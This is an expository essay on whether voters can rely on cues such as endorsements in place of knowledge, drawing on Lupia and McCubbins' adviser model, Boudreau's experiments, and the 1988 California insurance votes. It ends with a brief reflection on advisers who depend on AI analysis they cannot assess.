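# Voting on cues: when information shortcuts can replace understanding, and what AI-generated analysis changes

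## What voting cues are and what counts as a competent vote

A voting cue is information about who supports or opposes an option, which a voter uses in place of facts about the option itself. Party labels, newspaper endorsements and union recommendations are cues. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether people who vote this way choose roughly what they would have chosen if they had studied the options carefully. The question is most pressing where citizens vote directly on laws.

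On 3 November 2026, Californians voted on fourteen ballot measures, which are proposed laws or policies that citizens vote on themselves, including initiatives and referenda. A hypothetical voter reaches Proposition 41 having read nothing about it. She learns from the title that it prohibits new state taxes that "exclude revenues from state spending limit" and requires audits for certain other taxes, but she doesn't know what the limit is or which taxes are exempt from it. California also prints short lists of supporters and opponents on the ballot, and she knows some of the names. *General Election* (Johnson, 2026), a memorandum to county election officials, lists a society of accountants, an Asian-American chamber of commerce and the state taxpayers' association in favour, and Senator Bernie Sanders and a health workers' union against. She likes Sanders, so she votes no.

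If she had opened the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 41*, the official voter guide's pages on the measure, she would have found that the state's Legislative Analyst put its net fiscal effect at "unknown". A small box also gave the most important fact, that the same ballot carried Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth. The analyst explained that courts could block that tax, even if a majority approved it, if Proposition 41 won more yes votes. The opponents wrote about little else, while the supporters wrote about audits and transparency and never mentioned Proposition 40.

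The ballot label for Proposition 41 did not mention it either, but a voter could have worked out the connection from the names of each measure's supporters and opponents. The California Secretary of State's *Quick Reference Guide* lists Sanders and the health workers' union as supporting Proposition 40 and opposing 41, and the taxpayers' association as opposing 40 and supporting 41. Anyone with a view on taxing billionaires could use these positions to decide how to vote on the audits measure without knowing what a state spending limit is.

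Voters rejected both Proposition 41 (KGTV, *California voters reject Proposition 41, AP reports*, 2026) and the billionaire tax, which lost by 52.9 to 47.1 percent (Newsweek, *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide*, 2026). The conflict between the two measures never reached a court.

An adviser is any person, organisation or system whose position voters use as a cue. An information shortcut, which psychologists call a heuristic, is a simple rule for deciding with little information, such as voting with Sanders or with one's party. A low-information voter knows few facts about the choice at hand, whatever their general education. A surgeon can easily be one on Proposition 5, which concerned the rules for recalling state officials. The ballot gave voters no adviser to follow on that measure, because nobody had submitted a name for either list. Proposition 40 had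 plenty of names, but a loyal Democrat found Governor Gavin Newsom on one side and Sanders on the other.

### Why studying the measure rarely pays

The standard explanation of why so few people read the guide goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, who in 1957 treated political information as something that takes voters time and effort to acquire. If studying a measure raises a voter's chance of choosing correctly by q, the right outcome is worth B to her, and her single vote decides the result with probability p, then studying is worth q × p × B to her. She should study only if that exceeds the value of her time. Suppose q is 0.3 and B is $10,000, which is generous for most measures, and p is one in ten million (it would be higher in a contest that looks tied and far lower in a lopsided one). Studying is then worth three hundredths of a cent. Economists call this rational ignorance, meaning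 that a sensible person who cares about the outcome still has almost no reason to study the measure. Nearly 11 million people voted on Proposition 40, and the margin was about 630,000.

This may not hold for altruists, who count the benefit to everybody. The law professor Ilya Somin (2004) argues in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that it does, because even complete altruists could do more good by giving the same hours to charity. But if the right outcome is worth $100 to each of California's roughly 39 million residents, the same formula gives about $117, which might well justify an evening with the voter guide. Still, an altruist would need to be confident that an evening's reading improves her judgement that much, and she has thirteen other measures to read about.

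A more familiar objection is that, by the same arithmetic, people shouldn't vote at all, yet millions do. Somin replies that voting takes much less time and effort than studying the issues. A sense of duty, or an inflated idea of one's own influence, can be enough to get someone to the polls but not enough to make them read constitutional amendments. This is plausible, but it means the theory explains voters' ignorance better than it explains turnout.

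Survey results fit the theory. Somin analyzed 31 questions from the 2000 National Election Study, a large academic survey of American voters. Respondents got 14.4 right on average, and about a quarter did no better than random guessing. Only 15 percent could name any candidate for the House of Representatives in their district. These figures are old, but Somin also notes that political knowledge had barely risen since the late 1930s, despite a huge expansion of schooling and available news.

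Some of the deficit may come from lack of effort during the interview. Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia found that people score higher when researchers pay them for correct answers or give them extra time. The economics site Econlib (2006) reported this result while disputing Lupia's wider defence of voters. If anything, the effect of payment supports Downs, because it suggests that people try harder when a right answer earns them something, which it almost never does at the polls.

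### The same choice with more information

These people vote badly only if they needed the facts they lack. Lupia, a political scientist and persistent defender of the low-information voter, ties competence to a task. On a ballot measure, the task is to choose between yes and no. *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) defines a voter as competent at this task if changing what she knows, for example by giving her much more information, would not change her vote.

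By this standard, the voter who followed Sanders cast a competent vote, though an uninformed one, if she favours the billionaire tax and would still have voted no on Proposition 41 after learning that it could cancel that tax. Her neighbour also favours the tax, but he voted yes because he liked the sound of audits. His vote was not competent, even if he knows enough about politics to name every Supreme Court justice.

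That last point is the core of Lupia's complaint about knowledge surveys. Scholars who infer a bad vote from a failed quiz need to show that the choice required knowing the quiz facts, and Lupia points out in *Necessary Conditions for Improving Civic Competence* that many critics of voters never try. In the survey Somin used, 11 percent of respondents could identify the Chief Justice, but it is hard to think of a ballot measure on which knowing this would help. Lupia suspects professional vanity, and in the abstract of *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* he charges writers with judging voters by a "self-serving worldview". A critic at Econlib (2009) answered that every serious researcher has long accepted that quiz knowledge and competence don't always go together. If so, a low score is much weaker evidence of incompetence than people usually assume.

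The definition leaves unclear how much "more" information a voter needs. Our voter might say yes after reading the title, no after reading about Proposition 40, and yes again after an economist persuades her that the billionaire tax would drive away more revenue than it raised. Each addition changes which vote counts as competent. Lupia specifies the information in advance, such as where a given set of candidates stands on a given list of issues, and drops omniscience as a standard because nobody meets it. This makes competence measurable, but the result depends on what someone chose to put on the list.

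The other awkward feature is that a vote can be competent by luck. With two options, a coin toss matches the informed choice half the time, so a voter who tossed a coin for all fourteen measures could expect to cast about seven competent votes. One match is therefore very weak evidence that a shortcut works. Researchers need to know how often the shortcut leads to the informed choice across many voters and measures, and whether it does so more often than a coin toss.

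A competent vote in this sense also differs from the objectively best vote. Competence is judged against the voter's own aims, so two people who want different things can both vote competently on opposite sides. Informed people can also vote competently and all turn out to be wrong. The union behind Proposition 40 projected about $100 billion in revenue, the Legislative Analyst expected "tens of billions", and Newsweek reported sharp disagreement among economists about whether the state would gain money overall. Even a voter who knew all of this would have been uncertain about the measure's effect.

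Matching an informed choice also doesn't amount to understanding it. The voter who followed Sanders cast the vote she would have wanted, but she cannot explain why it was right. If a friend tells her that the measure is only about audits, she has no answer. If the legislature later proposes the same audits without the clause that threatened the billionaire tax, she won't know that the reason to vote no is gone, and she will have to look for Sanders's name again. And if Sanders has misread the measure, she won't be able to tell. This may not bother someone who cares only about the outcome of the election, so long as the advisers are good, but however often the votes match, it will matter a good deal to someone who thinks that voters should be able to give reasons for the laws they impose on each other.

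### Optimists and sceptics

Scholars who defend shortcuts mostly accept the survey results but deny that they matter much. The usual reference is *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), by the political scientist Samuel Popkin. *Political Knowledge*, a philosophical article on how to measure what voters know, classes Popkin among the "revisionists", who hold that voters make up for missing facts with party cues and other rules of thumb. Many of Popkin's examples concern candidates, whose party and personal manner voters can observe. Ballot measures offer no personal manner to observe and usually no party label, so Lupia looks to endorsements, and his best-known evidence comes from California's 1988 votes on insurance reform. He also compares voters with legislators, which critics of voters tend not to do. Legislators face hundreds or thousands of bills and vote on most of them by shortcut too, leaving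 the fact-finding to committees, which leave much of it to civil servants and experts. It is not obvious why relying on cues should disqualify citizens but not their representatives.

The sceptics start from Philip Converse, whose 1964 essay on mass belief systems found that most people, perhaps 90 percent in Econlib's (2006) summary, do not form political opinions from knowledge of current events and an understanding of how different positions fit together. Somin builds on this to criticise cues directly. To follow an opinion leader well, a voter has to choose the right one and then monitor them, which takes the knowledge that the shortcut was meant to make unnecessary. Activists hold more extreme views than the public, and they have a reason to exaggerate because their standing rises with the attention their cause gets. A voter cannot judge them by results, as she might judge a plumber,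 because she rarely knows which social outcomes a policy caused. Somin adds that ignorant voters' random mistakes cancel out in a large electorate, but people who follow the same misleading cue make the same mistake. Somin therefore argues for a smaller and more decentralised government, which would give voters less to keep track of.

Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is for voters to know whom to trust. Lupia argues that following an endorsement leads to a competent vote only if the voter is right about the adviser's knowledge and interests. Somin thinks voters usually can't judge these. That seems too pessimistic for Proposition 41, since most Californians could guess where Sanders stood on taxing billionaires without studying public finance. It is much more plausible when the adviser is unfamiliar, such as a committee that calls itself a coalition of taxpayers and good-government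 advocates. *If Democracies Need Informed Voters, How Can They Thrive While Expanding Enfranchisement?* quotes a more basic worry from Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, that citizens need factual knowledge to "discern their real interests" in the first place. Voters who are wrong about their own interests can confidently choose the wrong adviser.

### When the adviser relies on AI

Both camps assume that someone early in the process understands the measure. The voter trusts the union, whose policy analyst has read the text and can explain it to a doubtful colleague. Advisers increasingly use AI systems for this work. A model can summarise an initiative, look for conflicts with the rest of the ballot and project the revenue, but the staff who write the endorsement may have no way to judge whether the projection is sound. (Voters can also ask a chatbot directly, bypassing the union.)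 The voter now defers to an adviser who in turn defers to another source.

By Lupia's definition she may still vote competently, and she may do so more often if the AI's analysis is better than the old policy analyst's. But whether the union knows what it is talking about now depends on the quality of a system that the union cannot assess either. Her vote could match the informed choice on every measure while nobody, from her to the people who signed the endorsement, can explain why.

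## When following an adviser leads to the right choice

Lupia defended cues only conditionally from the start. Lupia's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), modelled elections in which voters choose between a proposal and the status quo without full information. The result matched what a fully informed majority would want only if voters had enough chances to take cues from credible participants. Without such cues, rational voters could vote for the outcome they liked least, so well-funded interests could manipulate the result.

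That leaves open what makes a participant credible. Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins proposed an answer in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, using a simple game about advice.

### The model

The game has two players, an adviser and a voter. The adviser, who may lie, tells the voter that a measure is "better" or "worse" for her than the status quo, and she then chooses yes or no. Unlike in an election with 11 million voters, her choice alone decides the outcome for both of them, which keeps the focus on what she should do to get the right result. A yes vote makes her better off if the measure is good and worse off if it is bad, while a no vote leaves her as she was.

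The voter is unsure about three things, and Lupia gives each a probability. With probability b, the measure is better for her. With probability c, she and the adviser have common interests, meaning he wants the outcome that is better for her. With probability k, he knows which outcome that is. The adviser knows his own interests and whether he is informed, but the voter knows only the probabilities, c and k.

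Suppose he expects her to follow his advice. If he knows the answer and shares her interests, he tells the truth. If he knows the answer and wants the opposite outcome, he lies, recommending bad measures and advising against good ones. If he doesn't know the answer, he says whatever seems likelier to get him the outcome he wants. But he is guessing from the same b that she already has, so she learns nothing new about the measure from what he says.

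She can't tell these advisers apart by listening to them. She should follow the advice if, given c and k, hearing "better" makes yes the better bet and hearing "worse" makes no the better bet. Neither player can then gain by behaving differently, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Lupia and McCubbins prove that this is the only equilibrium in which the advice carries information and words keep their usual meanings. The alternative is called babbling. She ignores the adviser, so he may as well say anything, which makes her right to ignore him.

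The informative equilibrium exists only if c is greater than one half. If the voter thinks the adviser is more likely to be an enemy than a friend, she will want to do the opposite of what he says. But an enemy who expected this would tell the truth, and then she would want to follow his advice, so neither side's strategy is stable. A separate theorem requires k to be greater than zero, because what an adviser says is unrelated to the facts if he certainly knows nothing.

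These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An adviser with a one-in-a-thousand chance of knowing the answer meets the theorem's condition on k but should hardly ever change anyone's mind.

### A simplified case

The exact conditions for following the adviser are messy, because they depend on b and on how much the voter could gain or lose. The following is a simplification. Let b be one half, and suppose a good measure would help her as much as a bad one would hurt her. An adviser who doesn't know the answer is then right half the time whatever he says, so he is no better than a coin flip. With probability k he does know, and in that case following him leads to the right vote with probability c. Her overall chance of voting correctly is

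kc + (1 − k)/2 = 1/2 + k(c − 1/2).

With c = 0.9 and k = 0.8, she is right 82 percent of the time. If the adviser is just as friendly but k is only 0.3, she is right 62 percent of the time, not much better than a coin flip.

An adviser's extra knowledge helps the voter only when c is above one half. If c is 0.4 and she follows the adviser, raising k from 0.3 to 1 lowers her chance of a correct vote from 47 to 40 percent, because an adviser whose interests conflict with hers misleads her more reliably when better informed. A somewhat untrustworthy expert can still be more useful than a fully trustworthy amateur. Following an adviser with c = 0.7 and k = 1 gives her a 70 percent chance of a correct vote, compared with 65 percent for one with c = 1 and k = 0.3.

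*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who faces a similar choice but can also consult both advisers. The leader may do better to exclude the loyal adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. But if the informed adviser's bias grows large enough, the leader replaces him.

The voter's starting opinion matters too. Suppose she already thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the measure is good. If she ignores all advisers and votes yes, she is right 80 percent of the time. An adviser who is right 82 percent of the time is barely worth following, and one who is right 62 percent of the time is not, even though he is friendly and sometimes knows the answer. This assumes that uninformed advisers pick their answer at random. So following a cue that would help someone with no opinion could make a better-informed voter worse off.

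### Being persuaded and being right

So far c and k have been the voter's beliefs, which could be wrong. Lupia and McCubbins therefore distinguish persuasion from reasoned choice. Persuasion happens when the adviser's statement changes what the voter thinks. Without outside safeguards, it requires her to believe that the adviser shares her interests and is knowledgeable. A reasoned choice amounts to a competent vote. Unless she already knows enough to make one alone, it requires her beliefs about the adviser to be correct.

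Suppose a voter reads the name of the committee that calls itself a coalition of taxpayers and good-government advocates. She puts c at 0.9 and k at 0.8, and expects to be right 82 percent of the time. If a company that would profit at her expense set up the committee, and the true c is 0.2, she will be right 26 percent of the time, even though she applies the model correctly given what she believes. She would be right almost twice as often if she tossed a coin.

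The opposite mistake, underestimating c, is harder to notice because nobody has deceived her and she may even be pleased with her scepticism. If the true c is 0.9 but she puts it at 0.4, she ignores good advice and is right half the time when she could have been right 82 percent of the time.

Because of this distinction, people can count the theory's conditions differently while agreeing on its content. A description of persuasion needs only the two perceptions, while a description of a competent vote also needs them to be accurate, which can count as one more condition or two. Any count that includes common interests applies only where nothing else keeps the adviser honest.

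### What can replace common interests

Lupia and McCubbins call these other influences external forces, and they add three of them to the basic game.

Verification, for example by a fact-checker, gives some probability v that the truth replaces the adviser's statement before the voter acts on it. If the adviser knows the answer, wants the wrong outcome and always lies, a voter who follows what she hears is right with probability v. In the even case, where b is one half, she should therefore follow what she hears whenever v is greater than one half, even if she knows the adviser wants the wrong outcome. The prospect of correction may also discourage him from lying.

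A penalty for lying works differently, by changing what the adviser wants to say instead of changing the statement itself. If the penalty is larger than anything he could gain by fooling the voter, he tells the truth whichever side he is on. But someone must be able to establish that he lied. The penalty also doesn't change k, because an adviser who sincerely passes on a bad analysis, including an AI analysis that he can't assess, isn't lying.

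Costly speech is the weakest of the three. If the voter can see that the adviser gave something up to speak, she learns that he expects the outcome to be worth at least that much to him. A union that spends $5 million opposing a measure clearly thinks the measure matters, but the voter still has to know whether the union's interests are the same as hers.

All of these have rough equivalents outside the model. Witnesses can go to prison for perjury, politicians can lose their reputations, and opposing lawyers and journalists check what people say. Lupia and McCubbins (2000) argue in *The Institutional Foundations of Political Competence* that political institutions help citizens mainly by shaping their beliefs about whom they can trust. Lupia recommends circulating information about endorsements and making it easier to "follow the money". Both would help voters estimate c but give them little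 information about k.

### Opponents and biased advisers

A known enemy's advice is useless in the basic game, even though people often learn from their opponents' positions in real life. The adviser in the game is talking to the voter and can adjust what he says to her. If he knows that she will do the opposite of what he says, he can recommend the option he doesn't want her to choose.

Endorsements are usually public and mostly aimed at the endorser's own supporters, so an endorser can't mislead its opponents without also confusing its supporters. When the state taxpayers' association backed Proposition 41, it was trying to win over people who dislike taxes. Pretending to oppose the measure might have misled supporters of the billionaire tax, but it would have confused those people too. A supporter of the tax could therefore see the association's endorsement and vote no.

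A biased adviser can even be more useful than a neutral one. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) works out when a rational decision maker should prefer biased advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy and explains that when a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, it gives the decision maker information that a neutral adviser could not.

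Suppose a voter thinks a proposed tax has only a 25 percent chance of being good for her. A neutral expert who is right 70 percent of the time endorses it. By Bayes' rule, which is used to calculate how much evidence should change a belief, she should now put the chance at 44 percent, so she still votes no. She would also vote no if he opposed the tax, so consulting him is pointless. Now suppose an anti-tax group endorses only 20 percent of the taxes that would be good for her and 2 percent of the bad ones. If it endorses this tax, she should put the chance at 77 percent and vote yes. The group will endorse only about one in fifteen such taxes, but when it does, its endorsement changes her vote.

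Calvert concludes that under reasonable circumstances a rational person will seek out advisers who share her leanings, even if neutral advice is no harder to get. This looks closed-minded, and often it probably is. She benefits only if she changes her mind when those advisers recommend against their shared leanings.

This is compatible with the requirement that c exceed one half. The anti-tax group may disagree with the voter about most taxes, but given that it has endorsed this one, they very likely want the same result. She needs to judge c for the particular recommendation, using the group's general outlook only as a starting point. The example also assumes that the group states its sincere view, which a clever group might not do once it knew that voters were looking for unexpected endorsements.

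### Coin tosses and talk-show hosts

Lupia and McCubbins tested their model by asking people to predict coin tosses. One subject, the adviser, recommended heads or tails to another, the voter, who earned $1 for each correct prediction. Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew how the coin had landed, and whether he earned money when the voter was right or when the voter was wrong. In some trials the researchers added a penalty for lying, a cost of speaking or a chance of verification. Guessing alone is right about half the time, so if voters did reliably better than 50 percent, the advice must have helped them.

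The experiment also tested persuasion separately from reasoned choice. The model predicted that voters would follow the adviser and choose correctly in some trials, follow him without choosing well in others, and neither follow him nor choose well in the rest. Lupia concluded that people could choose competently without detailed information in a range of such settings. The results are good evidence that people respond sensibly to an adviser's incentives when they know the odds, but weaker evidence about elections, where no one tells voters how likely a committee is to be on their side.

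A telephone survey experiment with 1,464 respondents used real advisers. Interviewers asked whether spending money to build more prisons was a good idea. A fifth of the respondents heard only the question. Before asking the others, interviewers told them that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. Each of these four versions went to a fifth of the respondents. Respondents also said how much they thought the host knew about the effects of building prisons, and how often they agreed with him on political issues.

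The model implies that the host's position should most influence people who think he knows the subject and usually agrees with them. Lupia interprets the results this way and calls perceived knowledge and trust "the fundamental source effects". On this account, a shared ideology persuades people only because it leads them to expect the speaker to know the subject and agree with them.

The experiment randomly assigned which host and position each respondent heard, so it can show that a host influenced a given group. But trust in Limbaugh wasn't random, and the people who trusted him presumably differed from other respondents in many ways. The order of the questions may also be a problem. If respondents rated the host after giving their own view on prisons, some may have called him knowledgeable because he had just agreed with them. The experiment also measured only persuasion, so it can't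 show whether anyone reached the right view about prisons.

### Maths problems with a right answer

Boudreau (2007), in *When do simple cues make citizens smart?*, solved that last difficulty by replacing political questions with maths problems. Undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, the American college admissions test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked through 24 problems alone. In the other groups, the experimenter showed the correct answer to one randomly chosen student, who then endorsed an answer. This endorser could lie. The experimenter read out the endorsement before the others chose.

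Boudreau varied the endorser's incentives, and everyone knew the rules. In the common-interests condition, the endorser earned 50 cents for every student who got the problem right. In all the other conditions, the endorser earned 50 cents for every student who got it wrong, but faced either a fixed penalty for lying or some chance that the experimenter would silently correct a false statement and charge the endorser $2.

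A $15 penalty for lying is enough to guarantee honesty. With eleven students choosing, an endorser who tells the truth loses at most $5.50, while one who lies and fools all eleven loses $9.50, which is the $15 penalty minus $5.50 in earnings. With a $5 or $1 penalty, lying can pay if it misleads enough students.

The table gives average earnings per problem, out of a maximum of 50 cents. The lower scorers had SAT maths scores of 450 to 620, and the top scorers had 740 to 800.

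| Condition | All students | Lower scorers | Top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorser | $0.13 | $0.07 | $0.25 |
| Common interests | $0.42 | $0.36 | $0.42 |
| $15 penalty | $0.39 | $0.36 | $0.43 |
| 100% verification | $0.39 | $0.43 | $0.42 |
| $5 penalty | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| $1 penalty | $0.17 | $0.13 | $0.23 |
| 90% verification | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.27 |
| 70% verification | $0.16 | $0.18 | $0.15 |
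| 50% verification | $0.23 | $0.26 | $0.25 |
| 30% verification | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.15 |

When the endorser clearly had a reason to be honest, average earnings roughly tripled, and the gap between lower and top scorers was no longer statistically significant. This result strongly supports the use of shortcuts, because students who were bad at the task did about as well as those who were very good at it by following an adviser they had reason to trust.

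When the endorser's incentives were less clear, the benefits were smaller and erratic. Students did better with a $1 penalty than with a $5 one, and better with 50 percent verification than with 70 percent. Some of this variation is probably noise, since a few of these groups had only 30 to 40 students. Boudreau made no predictions for these conditions, because what the endorser should say and what the students should believe depend on each other.

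Boudreau calls the cue fragile, which seems right overall. But the lower scorers did significantly better than their counterparts in the control group in four of the six unclear conditions, while the top scorers did so in none. The people who most needed help often got some, even from an adviser with a motive to deceive them. Boudreau also reports no significant gap between the two groups of scorers under the $5 penalty, but they earned 6 and 19 cents, so this is weak evidence that the endorser made them equal.

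In the 90 percent condition, the experimenter corrected nine in ten false statements on average, so a student who always followed the announced answer could expect to earn at least 40 cents per problem. The actual average was 25 cents. Unless the dice rolls left far more false statements uncorrected than expected, students lost money by distrusting advice that was nearly always true. Sceptics of shortcuts mostly worry about a different mistake, that voters trust the wrong people. Boudreau notes that the students were very averse to risk and often left problems blank, which would explain part of the loss.

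The endorser had seen the correct answer in all of these conditions, so k was always 1. The experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how people handle doubts about an adviser's motives, but none about doubts over competence.

### Adding a safeguard or a second adviser

Boudreau then combined two safeguards on a single endorser, a penalty and a chance of verification. Boudreau calls these "two cues", but the students still heard only one recommendation.

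Two weak safeguards worked much better together than either did alone. Students earned 8 cents per problem with a 30 percent chance of verification and 17 cents with a $1 penalty, but 26 cents with both. They earned 29 cents with the $1 penalty and a 70 percent chance of verification. Adding a weak safeguard to a strong one made no significant difference. Students earned 39 cents with a $15 penalty alone and 38 cents with a 30 percent chance of verification added. They earned 43 cents with certain verification alone and 47 cents with a $1 penalty added. The 43-cent figure comes from a smaller group than the one in the table.

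Boudreau suggests that people save effort by ignoring a second cue when the first is good enough. For the strongest safeguards, a simpler explanation is that the second cue adds nothing. If a $15 penalty already guarantees that the endorser will tell the truth, a small chance of verification can't make the endorser more honest, so students who understand the penalty can ignore the verification. This doesn't explain the result for 90 percent verification, where adding a $1 penalty raised earnings only from 25 to 28 cents, although they could have risen much more.

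The last experiment, which Boudreau ran with McCubbins, added a second adviser. Both advisers knew the answer, but one gained when the students were right and the other when they were wrong. The students knew that the two were adversaries but not which one was on their side.

In Boudreau and McCubbins's model, competition between two experts doesn't help the voter learn the truth. She can't tell which expert to believe when they disagree, or whether both are lying when they agree. She does best to rely on her own opinion, and since the experts expect this, neither has a particular reason to be honest.

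The students behaved much as the model predicts. The friendly expert told the truth in ten of twelve trials, and the hostile one lied in nine of twelve. Students who heard them earned 19 cents per problem, not significantly more than the 13 cents earned by a control group working alone. When lying carried a $15 penalty, the hostile expert told the truth in eleven of twelve trials, and students earned 43 cents, compared with 11 cents for the control group on the same problems. When statements were certain to be verified, students earned the full 50 cents.

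Boudreau and McCubbins aim this result at political scientists who want to inform citizens through panels of competing experts, and warn that such events often lack any penalty for misleading the audience. The warning is reasonable when the audience doesn't know the experts. But the experiment fixes c at one half for each expert, the value at which advice becomes useless under the original theorem. Voters who can identify even one of the competing advisers as a friend are in a much better position. On Proposition 41, the disagreement between Sanders and the taxpayers' association made the choice easier for anyone who knew where the two stood on taxing billionaires.

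## The 1988 California insurance votes and later ballot-measure studies

In November 1988, after car insurance premiums had soared for five years, Californians voted on rival measures put on the ballot by insurers, trial lawyers and consumer activists. Voters in the laboratory experiments had been told what their adviser stood to gain, but Californians had to work that out for themselves, and the insurance companies spent a lot of money making it difficult. Lupia surveyed these voters to find out whether a cue could replace facts.

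### Five measures on one ballot

The table's sponsors come from *The Times Poll*, an October 1988 Los Angeles Times report, and its nearly complete results come from the same newspaper's *Final Election Vote Returns*. It lists only the provisions that Lupia later asked voters about.

| Measure | Main backer | Provisions | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | Discounts for good drivers | 41.0% |
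| Proposition 101 | An insurance executive, Harry Miller, and a state assemblyman | Limits on lawyers' fees | 13.3% |
| Proposition 103 | Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate | Discounts for good drivers, ban on redlining | 51.1% |
| Proposition 104 | Insurance industry | No-fault insurance, limits on lawyers' fees | 25.3% |
| Proposition 106 | Insurance industry | Limits on lawyers' fees | 46.7% |

Under no-fault insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, whoever caused the crash. Redlining means charging drivers more, or refusing to cover them, because of the neighbourhood they live in.

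The campaigns cost at least $81 million, according to *Orange County's Long Ballot List Has 2 Hot Races*, in the Los Angeles Times. Insurers spent more than $65 million of this, trial lawyers about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million. The insurers passed some of their money through organisations that looked like consumer groups, and when polls showed their own measures losing, they turned to attacking Propositions 100 and 103. In a poll reported in the Times's *The State* (1988), 81 percent of respondents said the television commercials had made the issues more confusing, and 15 percent said the commercials had made them easier to understand.

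Propositions 100 and 103 would both have cut rates, tightened regulation and rewarded good drivers, but only Proposition 103, Nader's measure, passed. *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests*, a post-election analysis also in the Los Angeles Times, attributed the difference to the sponsors. Voters connected Proposition 100 with the trial lawyers, while 103 was the measure they connected least with any special interest. The results are what one would expect if many people voted based on who was behind each measure, but they are only suggestive because the two measures weren't identical.

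### Lupia's exit poll

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) tested this idea with an exit poll in a single city. To gauge what voters knew about the content of the five measures, Lupia asked four questions, each about which measure would enact a particular policy, such as no-fault insurance. Lupia also asked where the insurance industry stood on each measure.

The main comparison involved three groups of voters. The first scored well on the policy questions and knew the industry's position. The second scored badly but knew the position, and the third scored badly and didn't know it. If the cue works as a substitute for facts, the first two groups should vote alike, and the third should vote differently.

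Low scorers who knew the cue voted almost exactly like high scorers who knew it. The two groups' shares of yes votes differed by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any of the five measures and were identical on Proposition 104. Low scorers who didn't know the cue differed from the high scorers by 8 to 49 points, with the largest gap on Proposition 103, the only measure that passed. Lupia concluded that the cue had allowed badly informed voters to "emulate the behavior of relatively well informed voters".

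In Lupia's regressions, voters who knew an interest group's position were generally more likely to vote against that position. Those who knew that insurers opposed Proposition 103 were more likely to vote for it, while those who knew that insurers backed Proposition 106 or that trial lawyers backed Proposition 100 were more likely to vote against those measures. On Proposition 103, knowing the cue was less strongly linked to voting yes among people with higher knowledge scores, which fits the idea that facts and cues can replace each other.

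### A flaw in the knowledge score

A reanalysis of the original data, published in 2019 for the article's 25th anniversary, found a problem with how Lupia scored knowledge. The four questions and five measures made a grid of 20 boxes, of which respondents should have ticked 7 and left 13 empty. They got a point for each box they correctly ticked or correctly left empty, and anyone with 10 or more points counted as well informed.

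This scoring could make uninformed voters look well informed. Someone who left the entire grid blank would have scored 13 and joined the well-informed group, while someone who honestly answered "don't know" to all four questions would have scored zero. Only about 3 percent of respondents gained points by leaving questions blank, but guessing could also raise a score. A voter who ticked one measure at random for each question would score at least 9, because most of the other boxes should be empty. One correct guess would raise that to 11, and the chance of getting at least one of the four right is about 85 percent.

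In the reanalysis's simulations, guessers who ticked varying numbers of boxes did less well, but about 56 percent of them still passed as well informed after patterns that no sensible person would produce were removed. Of Lupia's actual respondents, 71 percent passed. Many of the "informed" voters may therefore have known little more than the voters Lupia compared them with, which would help explain why the two groups voted so similarly when both knew the cue.

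The reanalysis used a stricter score, which gave a point for each correct tick, took one away for each wrong tick and ignored empty boxes. With a cutoff of 2 points, half the respondents counted as well informed, and someone who guessed had only about a 5 percent chance of reaching the cutoff. The next table shows how many percentage points each group's yes vote was from that of voters who had both a high score and the cue.

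| Measure | Low score, knew cue (original scoring) | Low score, knew cue (revised) | High score, no cue (revised) | Low score, no cue (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 29.2 | 35.2 |

Lupia's finding holds, but in a weaker form. Low scorers who knew the cue were much closer to the benchmark than low scorers who didn't, though they were now distinguishable from it. An 8-point difference is easily enough to decide a close election. The result also depends somewhat on the cutoff. If voters needed a score of 3 instead of 2 to count as well informed, low scorers who knew the cue were 10.5 points from the benchmark on Proposition 103, while high scorers who didn't know it were only 7 points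 away.

The most interesting column covers high scorers who didn't know the cue, a group Lupia's original comparison left out. At the 2-point cutoff, these voters were further from the benchmark on every measure than people who knew the cue and little else. On Proposition 106 they were 29 points away. Voters evidently couldn't tell whether they should want a measure from knowing that it limited lawyers' fees, but they could judge fairly well from knowing that the insurance industry was paying for it.

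### Is the cue a substitute for knowledge?

That suggests a different reading of the study. When an industry disguises its support, knowing which measures it wants is considerable political knowledge, and arguably more useful than knowing which measure contains no-fault insurance. If the industry's position is what an informed voter most needed to know, the study compared people who had this knowledge with people who lacked it, and found that they voted very differently. This reading also makes front groups a much more serious problem. *Shortcuts to Deliberation* (Binder, Boudreau and Kousser, 2011), a review of research on cues in direct democracy, says the insurers' concealment misled some voters and influenced them to their detriment.

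The benchmark is also less demanding than the word "encyclopedias" implies. Lupia's questions covered what the measures contained but not how they would affect premiums, courts or insurers' willingness to sell policies in California. A voter could answer all four correctly and still change their mind after learning about those effects, so a high score didn't guarantee a competent vote.

Voters also weren't randomly assigned to learn the industry's position. Those who knew it may have followed the news more closely or already disliked insurers more, and either could have affected their votes. Some may have chosen Nader's measure for other reasons and then correctly guessed that insurers opposed it. An exit poll can't distinguish these possibilities from Lupia's explanation, that knowing the industry's position influenced how people voted.

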